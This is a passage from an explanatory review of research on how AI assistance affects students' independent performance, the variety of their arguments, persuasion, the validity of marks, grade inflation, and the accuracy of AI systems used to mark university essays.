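Larger experiments provide better evidence that using AI can make people do worse once it is gone, though on simpler tasks than essays. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

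Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed people who were weak at math from the control group but kept those who had copied answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on their scores on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points (71% and 77%), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

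Most people in the second AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results can't establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is not. The few who never used it solved 89%, well above the control group. Not using the AI can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably better from the start, although three easy problems had not revealed the difference. The people who asked for answers may also have been weaker from the start.

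In the third experiment, unaided performance was also worse in reading comprehension, which is closer to what an essay requires. But in all three experiments, people were tested minutes after a short session, so they may have given up more easily for a quarter of an hour without any lasting loss of skill. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them partly prevented this.

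*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed people for longer and measured how varied their ideas were. Sixty-one college students did creative tasks in a week-long experiment, some with ChatGPT and some without, and answered a follow-up 30 days later. ChatGPT improved students' performance while they had it. When they worked without it, on the seventh day and at the follow-up, their performance returned to its starting level, but their ideas remained more alike.

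This is the most direct evidence that homogenisation can persist after people stop using the tool, but it comes from a small group and from creative tasks, in which students don't have to defend a claim. The study's conclusion that ChatGPT "boxes" people's creative ability in the long run goes further than the performance results support, since participants only lost a temporary gain and returned to their starting level. A comparable test for essays would have students answer a new question unaided after a term with or without AI, and count how many of their reasons matched.

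### Confidence in writing alone

A student may be able to write without AI but doubt that they can. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied writing self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their ability to write. Thirteen Korean undergraduates each wrote two argumentative essays, one about recording volunteers' hours and the other about liberty and law. ChatGPT helped some students with ideas, some with sentences, some with both and some with neither. After each essay, students rated statements such as "I was able to use evidence effectively to support my claims".

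| Help from ChatGPT | Students | Average self-efficacy (0–100) | Change from first essay to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |
| Ideas | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Sentences | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| Ideas and sentences | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |

With so few students, one person can strongly affect an average. The low figure for unaided writers came mainly from a student who was used to AI and found it hard to work without it, and the large rise in the ideas group came mostly from one of its two members. The decline among students who got help with sentences was more consistent, since all five became less confident. Song and colleagues suggest that these students lost confidence because they compared their own drafts with ChatGPT's polished versions.

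Students rated the essay they had just written, so three of the four groups were rating work they had done with AI. A student could truthfully say she had used evidence well and still not know whether she could do it alone. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that full AI help may build confidence in writing with AI rather than in writing independently.

Low confidence could also lead students to use AI in the first place. Jelson and colleagues found that less confident writers asked ChatGPT for more help with wording and review. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a cycle in which students who hand a task to AI get less practice, become worse at it and then need more help. Its survey of students' habits suggests this could happen but does not show that their ability declined. The survey also found that older students and those with more AI experience were not necessarily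 more careful users.

### Opinions months later

The co-writing experiments don't show whether people's new opinions last, but some studies of persuasive chatbots have followed up with participants to find out. In these studies, people discussed a political question with an AI system instructed to persuade them, and nobody wrote an essay.

Hackenburg's team followed up with British adults a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025).

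A study with a longer follow-up found that much less of the effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated it again five to ten months later. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation and by 1.9 points at the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

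An average of 1.9 points could result from very different outcomes. If 100 people each moved 13 points, they might all have drifted back to within 2 points of their old opinion, or 85 might have returned to it completely while 15 kept the whole change. In the second case, most of the class would have forgotten the chatbot's argument, but a student like Daniel might have changed his mind permanently.

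These conversations also differed from writing with an assistant in that the AI's messages averaged nearly 300 words, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. An autocomplete tool that offers 24 words at a time might therefore have a weaker effect. But a student who works a suggestion into her own argument may remember it better than one who reads it in a chat, and she may see the same argument again with every essay. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

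### Talking points in a Yale seminar

Arguments from AI can also turn up in class discussion. In April 2026 CNN published a Yale student's report about classmates bringing chatbot talking points to seminars. Her report is good evidence that this happens in some seminars and bothers at least one person there. A student in the room can notice things that essays don't record, such as whether people respond to one another or read out prepared remarks.

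It can't show how common the practice is, or whether discussions used to be more varied. Students have long brought points from study guides to seminars, and a listener who suspects AI use may attribute any fluent generality to it. She also can't tell what her classmates believe. Someone who reads out a chatbot's case for standardised tests may have been persuaded by it or just needed something to say.

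The AI was not really gone either, since students had its arguments in front of them. To find out what students can do alone, a teacher could have half a class prepare with a chatbot and the other half from the reading, then ask everyone an unannounced question with laptops closed. If the chatbot group gave fewer distinct reasons, that would be better evidence of a lasting effect than talking points borrowed from the AI.

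### Chatbots and textbooks

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that shared AI systems will narrow how people reason as well as how they write. Language models favour common patterns in their training data, which overrepresents wealthy and English-speaking people. Millions of users then get similar wording, framings and ways of solving problems from a few companies' models. These patterns come to seem normal as users repeat them, and some of the resulting text is used to train the next models.

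Sourati and colleagues worry especially about step-by-step explanation, which developers encourage because it helps models get correct answers. People who see it constantly may start to treat it as the proper way to think, at the expense of intuition or analogy. To illustrate what could be lost, they cite research on how children group animals. Native American children from the Menominee tribe often grouped them by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to use biological categories. Both ways of reasoning are sensible, and a group that has both can notice more.

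The evidence is strongest for the first part of this argument, that models produce uniform text and that people adopt some of it. The claim that reasoning itself changes rests partly on Kosmyna's study and shares its weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that researchers lack long-term studies of memory, abstraction and reasoning strategies.

Their team's later study, described in the University of Southern California's *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (2026), covers more than 880,000 texts. People's writing began to vary less in complexity around the time ChatGPT was released. When the researchers had a model rewrite texts, the styles became more alike but the meaning mostly stayed the same. Dehghani warns that less varied language could narrow how people reason, but the rewrites are weak evidence for that because they mostly changed style, not meaning.

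News articles lost less variety than Reddit posts, possibly because newsrooms already enforce a house style. Schools also standardized writing long before chatbots, through shared textbooks, teachers and the five-paragraph essay. A class that had read one chapter on testing would probably have repeated its three main reasons, but people didn't usually take this as evidence that the students had lost the ability to think of others.

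Sourati and colleagues reply that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, while language models affect language, perspective and reasoning at once. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* makes the related point that people often mistake what they find through internet search for their own knowledge, but consult a chatbot as an authority, which may encourage them to hand over more of the thinking. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can also write a student's paragraph or adapt its reasons to her draft. But she can also ask it for objections that her textbook left out.

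The two sources also differ in how many people share them. Suppose ten schools use ten different textbooks, each with three reasons for or against standardised tests, and no reason appears in more than one book. Each class sees three reasons, and the country's students see 30 between them. If every school replaces its textbook with the same chatbot, which offers five reasons, each class sees five instead of three, but the whole country sees only those same five. A teacher would see more variety within a class, while someone marking a national exam would see less across schools.

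## Two assistants instead of one, and AI as an opponent

A chatbot's training and its role in students' writing may affect whether students who share it adopt its arguments. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* provided the first controlled evidence. For the study, Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers to write short argumentative essays on questions such as what students should learn at school.

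In each session, one person wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a later version that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Pressing the tab key brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to request these at least five times in each assisted essay but could reject them all. The researchers collected 100 essays of each kind.

They then had a model reduce each essay to a list of key points, and measured how much each list's wording overlapped with the lists for other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. Writers accepted about 70% of both models' suggestions, and each model supplied about a third of the text, so heavier use can't explain the difference. But the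 five suggestions InstructGPT offered at any one time were more alike than GPT-3's.

Padmakumar and He traced the extra similarity to the text InstructGPT had contributed. The key points that writers typed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. That is encouraging, but the researchers credited each key point to the writer or the model based on which had produced most of the matching sentence. If Ines read a suggestion about coaching and put it into her own words, the point would count as hers. This probably happens, since Bhat and colleagues found that topics from the assistant's suggestions also became more common in what writers typed themselves.

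Schools can't simply switch to a base model like GPT-3, which has had only basic training and tends to ramble instead of answering questions. The comparison also doesn't establish that preference training alone caused the narrowing, because InstructGPT was also trained on example answers.

### A second assistant with a different job

Another option is to give each writer two assistants. For *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) recruited 419 adults online to write an argumentative and a creative essay of 200–300 words each, in sessions of about five minutes. Some wrote alone. Others had one assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which answered questions and commented on their text in messages of up to 50 words.

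The remaining participants used both models. For argumentative essays, one model focused on counterarguments and persuasiveness, and the other on logic, evidence and organisation. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on structure. The researchers randomly chose which model got which role.

The researchers analysed the 247 people who passed an attention check and wrote at least 40 words for both essays. GPT-5.2 scored the essays for quality. A smaller model listed three to five key points in each essay, and the researchers used embeddings to compare the key points of essays on the same prompt. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

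| Comparison | Difference in quality (1–5 scale) | p | Difference in idea similarity | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant vs none | +0.332 | <0.0001 | +0.013 | 0.033 |
| Two assistants vs none | +0.234 | 0.0001 | +0.002 | 0.950 |
| Two assistants vs one | −0.098 | 0.363 | −0.011 | 0.065 |

The researchers calculated the p-values for similarity by randomly shuffling essays between the two groups 1,000 times and counting how often the difference was at least as large as the real one. In the comparison between one assistant and none, this happened in 3.3% of shuffles.

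Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair of assistants improved essays while preserving the variety of unassisted writing. But the difference between two assistants and one was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers adjusted the quality tests for making three comparisons, but don't report adjusting the similarity tests. With the same adjustment, the p-value for one assistant against none would be about 0.10, and none of the differences in similarity would be significant.

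The differences are also small. Similarity would rise from 0.735 to 0.748 if one in 20 pairs of key points became identical and the rest did not change. The figures combine argumentative and creative essays, so the increase could have come entirely from the creative ones.

The three groups may not have been comparable either. The statistics reported for the quality tests imply that about 122 people wrote alone, 66 had one assistant and 59 had two. If the researchers assigned recruits evenly, they must have excluded about one in eight of the people writing alone and more than half of those with assistants. People who found an assistant distracting and gave up after 30 words would be missing from the results, which could make the assistants look more helpful than they were.

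Even a clear result would leave the cause uncertain, because the design changed the number of assistants, their models and their roles at once. Giving one chatbot both roles would test the effect of the roles, and giving people two copies of the same model without roles would test the effect of having two assistants. Roles could plausibly matter, since different instructions changed the arguments in Inoshita's rewriting experiment. Mixing models seems less likely to help, because models from five companies mostly made the same main arguments in the newspaper debates.

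The second assistant may also have preserved variety by leading some people to ignore both assistants and write much as they would have alone. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and one said the suggestions left them "less focused and less sure about my direction". The group can't have ignored everything, though, because its essays were still better than the control group's.

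If a whole class used the same two assistants, their roles could create new similarities among the students' arguments, because the assistant that looks for counterarguments might give the same one to every student who supports testing.

A companion experiment on maths tested how well people did without help after practising, which the writing experiment didn't. People who had practised with an AI tutor and two AI "peers" that made typical mistakes later solved about 65% of problems unaided, compared with 59% after practising with the tutor alone and 42% after working without AI. The gap between the two tutor groups could easily be due to chance.

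### AI as a critic and an opponent

If an AI system only attacks an essay, the student still has to write the reply, so less of the system's wording should end up in the text. Derek Leben tried this in a 14-week business ethics course he taught at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. Students drafted a paper defending a policy, and he randomly assigned them to debate it with either a customised version of ChatGPT (83 students) or a classmate (86). The chatbot raised objections based on the ethical theory the student had used and on rival theories. The students then revised their papers, and later repeated the process with a second paper.

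Both groups' argumentation scores rose by similar amounts from the first paper to the second. No group went without a debate, so the improvement could have come from ordinary teaching and practice. Across the two papers, students who debated classmates scored higher for argumentation than those who debated the chatbot (p = 0.03), but not for their use of evidence. The university suggests that the chatbot's paragraphs of text may have overwhelmed students more than a classmate's spoken comments did.

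The study didn't measure how much students' arguments varied. Debating classmates may have an advantage there too, because students with different partners will probably hear different objections, while a chatbot may keep raising the same few.

In another semester-long course, with 154 students, models criticised the students' essays, and the students either revised them or rebutted the criticism. This choice could affect how much the essays vary. If a chatbot makes the point about coaching to ten supporters of testing and they all concede it, their essays gain the same qualification, whereas if they argue back, each may give a different reply.

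A larger study used AI only to give feedback. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Impacts of Generative AI as a “Feedback Partner” on Students’ Writing*, 424 students in 28 first-year writing courses got comments on their first drafts from either classmates or Microsoft's Copilot. The prompts stopped Copilot from writing new text for them. Second drafts improved in every group, but only students who went back to Copilot for another round of comments improved significantly more than those who got comments from classmates. They also revised more, so the AI's advice may not have caused the improvement. The researchers scored how well students supported claims with evidence, but again did not compare the essays with one another.

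A project at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden had students argue against a chatbot. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026) describes the assignment, set for 36 master's students on a text-mining course. Each student picked one of four statements, such as the claim that humans are born with an innate capacity for language, and asked a chatbot to argue for it. Students then had six days to write at least 300 words against the chatbot's argument, with academic references and without using AI.

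The researchers excluded one student, who admitted that AI had written most or all of the reply. The teacher, also one of the researchers, gave the other 35 replies an average of 4.3 out of 5 for logic, and student reviewers gave similar scores. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the exercise promotes critical thinking. The scores show that these students could write a logical reply, but master's students might already have been able to do that, and the study had no comparison group or earlier test that could show whether they had improved.

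It didn't measure variety either, although 14 students wrote about language and 13 about the meaning of pedagogy, enough on each topic to count how many of their reasons matched. Their conclusions were bound to be similar because everyone had to oppose the statement. Their reasons may have been similar too, since ChatGPT 5.1 wrote roughly 82% of the arguments they were answering. When a student replies to a chatbot point by point, the chatbot's points determine what the essay covers.

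Sometimes a teacher wants everyone to give the same answer. Another of the four statements was that statistically non-significant results indicate "no difference". This is a common mistake, and students should all reject the statement for much the same reason. A reader would make this mistake by taking the p-value of 0.950 in the two-assistant experiment as proof that two assistants leave variety unchanged.

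### Writing down one's own view first

Students could also write down what they think before they consult AI. This idea is based partly on interviews by Bhat and colleagues, who found that writers were often still working out their own ideas when a suggestion appeared, and then developed the suggested idea instead. Unlike the warnings that failed in earlier experiments, writing first might give students their own ideas to weigh against the suggestions.

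In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for reasons to support a claim about health, such as that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to think of at least three reasons first. Those who started alone gave reasons that overlapped less with the AI's, scoring 0.648 on a measure of shared words, compared with 0.899 for those who had GPT-4 from the start.

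Some of that gap was inevitable, since people can't copy their first three reasons from an AI they haven't used yet. Those who started alone also gave more reasons (an average of 5.6, compared with 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Their individual lists were not significantly more varied. Qin and colleagues didn't compare different people's lists, so their experiment can't show whether starting alone makes a group's arguments more varied. It might not, because students working alone may well think of the same first three reasons as their classmates.

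Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to a school essay. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's proposal for dealing with water contamination it had caused, in exchange for dropping lawsuits against it. Participants received seven documents of varying reliability and had to explain their decision in an essay. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments drawn from the documents.

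| Access to AI | Average essay score with 10 minutes | Average essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start did better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who started alone had higher averages, though none of the differences between pairs of groups was statistically significant. There is firmer evidence that the effect of when people got AI depended on how long they had. A student who starts an essay an hour before the deadline may benefit little from advice to write before using AI.

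People who started alone also made better use of the extra 20 minutes. Those who got AI at the end added an average of 1.8 arguments that hadn't appeared in its replies to them, while those who had it from the start added almost none. The researchers didn't check whether different participants had added the same arguments.

People who got access to AI at the end argued less one-sidedly than people who never had it. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for the proposal and the number against it. Among people given 30 minutes, the average gap was 3.4 for those who got AI at the end and 4.4 for those who never had it, although both groups made about five arguments. Late users may have kept their own reasons and added some for the other side.

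Limiting access to AI may also make essays less similar to its output. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), a small study, essays by people with unlimited access scored 0.552 for similarity to the AI's text, compared with 0.444 for those with limited access. Average grades were within about one percentage point of each other.

Only one of these experiments on timing and roles compared different people's work, and it used stories. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) split story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a new copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. On a scale where higher scores mean more variety, stories written entirely by people averaged 0.53 and those written entirely by AI averaged 0.19.

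When a person wrote the plan and AI did everything else, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and readers rated them about as creative. The added variety lasted through the AI's draft and both of its revisions. People who wrote a draft from an AI plan added much less variety. This gives some support to Winthrop's objection to brainstorming with a chatbot and then writing alone, although in this experiment the AI also revised the drafts, and its revisions may have removed some of what people had added. A plot also allows more freedom than an argument, which has to answer a set question with reasons that make sense.

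A teacher could test the advice on arguments by asking a randomly chosen half of a class to hand in a position and two reasons before opening a chatbot, then counting how many reasons the finished essays in each half shared. Committing to a position first might also make students less willing to change their minds, a concern that led Jakesch and colleagues to ask for opinions only after their writing task. If Daniel had first written down his point about uneven marking, he might have defended it more stubbornly against the chatbot's point about coaching. That would help keep the class's arguments varied, but it would hurt Daniel if the chatbot was right.

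## What an essay mark shows when AI may have supplied the argument

When a teacher gives Ines 68 for an essay on standardised tests, the mark is supposed to be evidence about Ines as well as the essay. The teacher first judges the argument on the page and gives it a number (the marking step). Someone then takes the number as evidence of how well Ines can reason (the attribution step). If a chatbot supplied her reasons, the essay may still deserve its 68, but the mark is poor evidence of her reasoning.

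Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, describe validity as a claim that teachers have to support with a chain of evidence, not a fixed property of an assignment. The same question could therefore produce good evidence in an exam hall and weak evidence as homework. How much the evidence weakens depends on what the AI contributed:

| What the chatbot supplied | What a high mark can still show | What it no longer shows |
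|---|---|---|
| Wording | The student can choose a claim and support it | The student can write clear prose alone |
| Reasons | The student can select and arrange reasons | The student can think of reasons |
| Claim | The student can defend a given position | The student can weigh a question and reach a position |
| Whole essay | The student can get a good essay from a chatbot | The student can do any of the above |

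The attribution step fails in every row, though for a different ability each time. Help with wording can also affect the marking step, because smooth prose may make a thin argument look stronger than it is, or let a marker see a good argument that clumsy English had hidden.

A single total doesn't show whether AI improved a student's wording or supplied part of the argument. Suppose Farah and Ines would each get 14 out of 20 without AI. A chatbot corrects Farah's wording, which earns her three more marks, and gives Ines an objection to answer, which also earns her three. Both essays get 17, but only Farah thought of her whole argument herself.

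A mark can also fail to reflect reasoning that is the student's own. In an experiment that OpenAI describes, students wrote marketing recommendations for a university store. Those who had done a critical-thinking exercise explained more clearly why their ideas might work and when they might fail. They scored no higher, because the marking scheme covered only how well the recommendations met two marketing goals.

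### Why this is not the same as cheating

A student can follow every rule and still get a mark that shows little about her reasoning. In the Boston University writing courses, which allowed some AI text, a student who let ChatGPT write the analysis did nothing wrong, but her grade would not show that she could analyse a source alone. Conversely, a student who checks her spelling with a chatbot at a school that bans all AI breaks a rule, but her mark for argument is as informative as it would have been without the chatbot.

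Dawson and colleagues argue that cheating matters mainly because it threatens validity, and that other things threaten it too. For example, an exam that a capable student cannot complete because of a disability also gives a false picture of her. On their view, a teacher who cannot tell whether a student did the work should give no credit for it, as an assessment result that need not be a punishment. They also place responsibility on whoever designs the task. They consider an assignment "not particularly useful for high-stakes assessment" if it works only when students avoid AI and nothing prevents students from using it. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*, a guide for teachers, calls this "a measurement problem before it is a moral problem".

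A ban that students ignore can make marks more misleading, because the teacher assumes that every mark reflects unaided work. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu make a similar objection to "traffic light" schemes, which label assignments red, amber or green according to how much AI they allow. Students learn the rules from the labels, but the assignment itself doesn't change.

AI-detection software doesn't solve the problem either. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, cites a test in which all 14 detectors were less than 80% accurate. In another test, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. Newer detectors may do better, though *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) still describes accurate detection outside controlled settings as unsolved. Even a perfect detector of AI wording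 would miss a chatbot's reasons if the student had reworded them. Asking students to declare their AI use is also unreliable. Ansari reports that 74% of students at one British business school left a compulsory declaration blank.

### Grades since ChatGPT

If AI is doing students' work, grades should have risen most in courses where it can do the most. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this with more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in courses with a lot of writing and coding than in other courses. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, and courses with many oral presentations had no comparable rise. If students had learned more, they should have done better in exams as well, so Chirikov concludes that AI was probably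 replacing some of their work.

The University of Michigan's records look less alarming. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 72,730 course offerings and found no effect on grades that held up under different assumptions about the pandemic. They ruled out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Chirikov's figure on a similar scale was 0.12, so the two studies differ more on whether the effect matters than on its size.

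Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also found no detectable weakening in the link between grades and college admissions test scores in courses where AI could do much of the work. This is some reassurance that grades have not become meaningless. But admissions tests measure general preparation, and grades could keep tracking that while becoming worse evidence of whether a student can build an argument. Instructors had also been moving from take-home work back towards exams and presentations, which may have helped preserve the link.

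### When a class's essays look alike

Jocelyn Leitzinger, who teaches business and society at the University of Illinois in Chicago, asked her students to write about discrimination they had witnessed. Dawn's *‘Writing is thinking’* (2025) reports that the victim in many of the stories was a woman called Sally. Leitzinger concluded that ChatGPT had picked the name. She could no longer use those stories to compare how well the students had thought about whatever they had witnessed.

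Convergence also makes ordinary marking errors more important. Examiners never agree perfectly, so the marks for a class vary partly because the essays differ and partly because of error. The share that comes from real differences is called reliability:

reliability = variance of essay quality / (variance of essay quality + variance of marking error)

Suppose the quality of a class's essays has a standard deviation of 10 marks, and the examiner's errors have a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If AI help halves the standard deviation of quality to 5 and the examiner is no more accurate, reliability falls to 25 / (25 + 25), or 0.5, which means half of the variance in marks is error.

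If Ines's essay deserves 70 and Daniel's deserves 60, an examiner with errors of that size will put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If AI help brings Daniel's essay up to 68, that rises to about 39%. Marking more carefully would reduce these errors, but the marks might then reflect which student had the better chatbot.

If every student gets full marks for answering an objection, the whole class may have learned how to do it, but the marks would be the same if a chatbot had answered it for all of them.

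In mathematics, teachers can at least compare homework with exams. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports that homework and midterm scores correlated at about 0.50 in a business calculus course but only 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced one. The study attributes the weaker correlation to AI, but the correlation would also be low if homework scores were bunched near the top for any reason.

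### Ashoka University's two rounds of essays

*What Data Reveals About AI and Student Writing*, from Ashoka University in India, describes an experiment that examined both students' marks and how they had earned them. Students wrote 500-word argumentative essays on questions from English, sociology, political science, history and international relations, working alone in one round and with AI in the next. The researchers, who teach at the university's writing centre, scored the introduction and thesis, claims, use of evidence, structure and style. They compared students in the university's English language teaching (ELT) group with the rest.

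Median scores rose in both groups, and AI narrowed the gaps between them on most criteria. The ELT students improved in style and organisation. In the introduction, where a writer has to say what the essay will argue, the advantage instead shifted between the groups. Students who had started with stronger skills still received the highest scores more often. The researchers concluded that AI had narrowed visible gaps "without necessarily fostering good argumentation".

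In nearly half of the logged chat sessions, AI wrote the entire body of the essay and the student edited it very little. No student used AI only to edit a draft they had researched and written alone. ELT students tended to give shorter prompts and did not question the answers, while some other students went back and forth with the chatbot.

The university's summary doesn't give scores or the number of students, so it is unclear how much the gaps narrowed. Everyone also wrote first without AI and then with it, so practice could have raised the later scores. A comparison group that wrote both essays without AI would have shown by how much. The chat logs are stronger evidence that many of the second essays can't be used to judge their writers' ability, because the logs don't depend on comparing the two sets of scores.

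The rising scores also did not reflect some losses in quality. Ashoka University's *AI in Academic Writing and Critical Thinking* reports a "linguistic and conceptual flattening" in the AI-assisted essays, which were fluent but short on context and depth of reasoning. The team drew argument graphs, diagrams that connect each claim to its evidence and to the thesis. On such a diagram, Ines's point about coaching would have no evidence attached, however well she phrased it. The researchers recommend scoring several features separately instead of giving one overall mark.

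KQED reports that at one American university, the gap in writing quality between weaker and stronger English speakers disappeared after ChatGPT's release and sometimes reversed. This can make marks fairer if poor English had been hiding good arguments, because the weaker speakers' marks may now be better evidence of their reasoning. But the marks are worse evidence if AI supplied the arguments as well. Scores alone can't show which happened, so a university would need something like Ashoka's chat logs to find out.

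### Three AI systems mark 761 psychology essays

In May 2026, the University of Cambridge announced the results of a large test of AI marking in *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The full paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. The test used 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities, which human examiners had already marked for the students' degrees.

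The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays out of 100. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays, then tested each model's most accurate prompt on the remaining 608. British universities class a mark of 70 or more as a First, 60–69 as an upper second (2:1), 50–59 as a lower second (2:2) and 40–49 as a Third. A weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the same class as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester essays.

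Even the best of these figures is less impressive than it looks, because human examiners gave a 2:1 to 53% of the Cambridge essays and about 36% of the Manchester essays. Giving every essay a 2:1 without reading it would therefore have come within ten percentage points of the AI average at Cambridge and slightly beaten it in Manchester. The AI marks still tended to rise with the human marks, with a correlation of 0.68 at Cambridge and 0.39 in Manchester. Earlier studies of human markers in comparable subjects found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93.

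All three models gave middling marks too often:

| Human mark | Average difference between the AI mark and the human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

When human examiners placed two essays 10 marks apart, the models typically placed them only about 3 apart. A second human examiner would also narrow the gap somewhat, because an unusually high mark is sometimes a lucky one. But the AI marks also varied much less overall, with standard deviations between 46% and 83% of the human ones, which luck doesn't explain. Neither telling the models to avoid bunching the marks nor giving them the university's full marking criteria improved any model's accuracy.

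Using several models did not remove the bias, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays. Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors had been independent. A university that checked one model's mark against another's could easily mistake this shared bias for confirmation that the mark was right.

The University of Cambridge suggested in May that agreement varied between the universities because their grade ranges differed. The full paper attributes only about an eighth of the difference in accuracy between Cambridge and Manchester to grade range. The Cambridge essays came from supervised exams and the Manchester ones from coursework, but the universities also differed in their questions, students and examiners, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. Corsi and colleagues advise universities considering AI marking to test it on their own essays, and again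 whenever the model changes.

### A reward for style

In the full analysis, longer essays and richer vocabulary went with higher marks from both the AI models and human examiners. Only sentence complexity was linked to the AI marks alone. This supports a narrower claim than the May announcement, which said the models rewarded "style over substance" by giving higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences.

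Overall, the AI marks were more closely related to measurable features of the writing than the human marks were. Those features, together with the university an essay came from, accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the averaged AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging exaggerates the contrast by smoothing out each model's quirks, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32%. The pattern was clear at Cambridge and Manchester and mostly absent at Nottingham. These are correlations, so a model may have given higher marks for something else that good stylists tend to do.

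*Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, a review of research on AI marking, found that studies often examined rhetoric and language but rarely whether an argument was logical or dealt with opposing views. In such studies, a system could agree well with human markers even if no one had checked whether it could follow an argument.

Marks given by AI could push students towards writing similar essays, but this is an inference. Corsi and colleagues warn of an incentive to write for the model instead of the discipline. They marked finished essays, though, and did not observe how students respond to AI marks.

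Bunched marks alone would not necessarily have this effect, because they shrink both the reward for an excellent, unusual essay and the penalty for an unusual one that fails. Mainly they give students less reason to improve. If Daniel spends a weekend raising his essay from 65 to 75 by human standards, an AI marker might give him only 3 more marks. He might then look for easier ways to gain them, such as longer sentences or a safer argument. The automatic evaluators in the newspaper debates tended to favour common arguments, and if AI markers in schools do too, students who learn what scores well would drop the arguments that set them apart.

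Students could learn this before they receive official marks, since many already ask chatbots to estimate the quality of their drafts. Readers rated recent application essays as more creative, which suggests that style can sway human markers too. A teacher could test the inference by telling a randomly chosen half of a class that AI would mark their essays, then comparing the reasons each half gives.

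The University of Cambridge proposes a smaller role for AI, in which a second examiner reviews any essay whose AI and human marks differ widely. But with these models, the largest differences would mostly involve Firsts and very weak essays. If the second examiner gave the AI mark any weight, the check could lower the marks of the most original students.

### What each remedy restores

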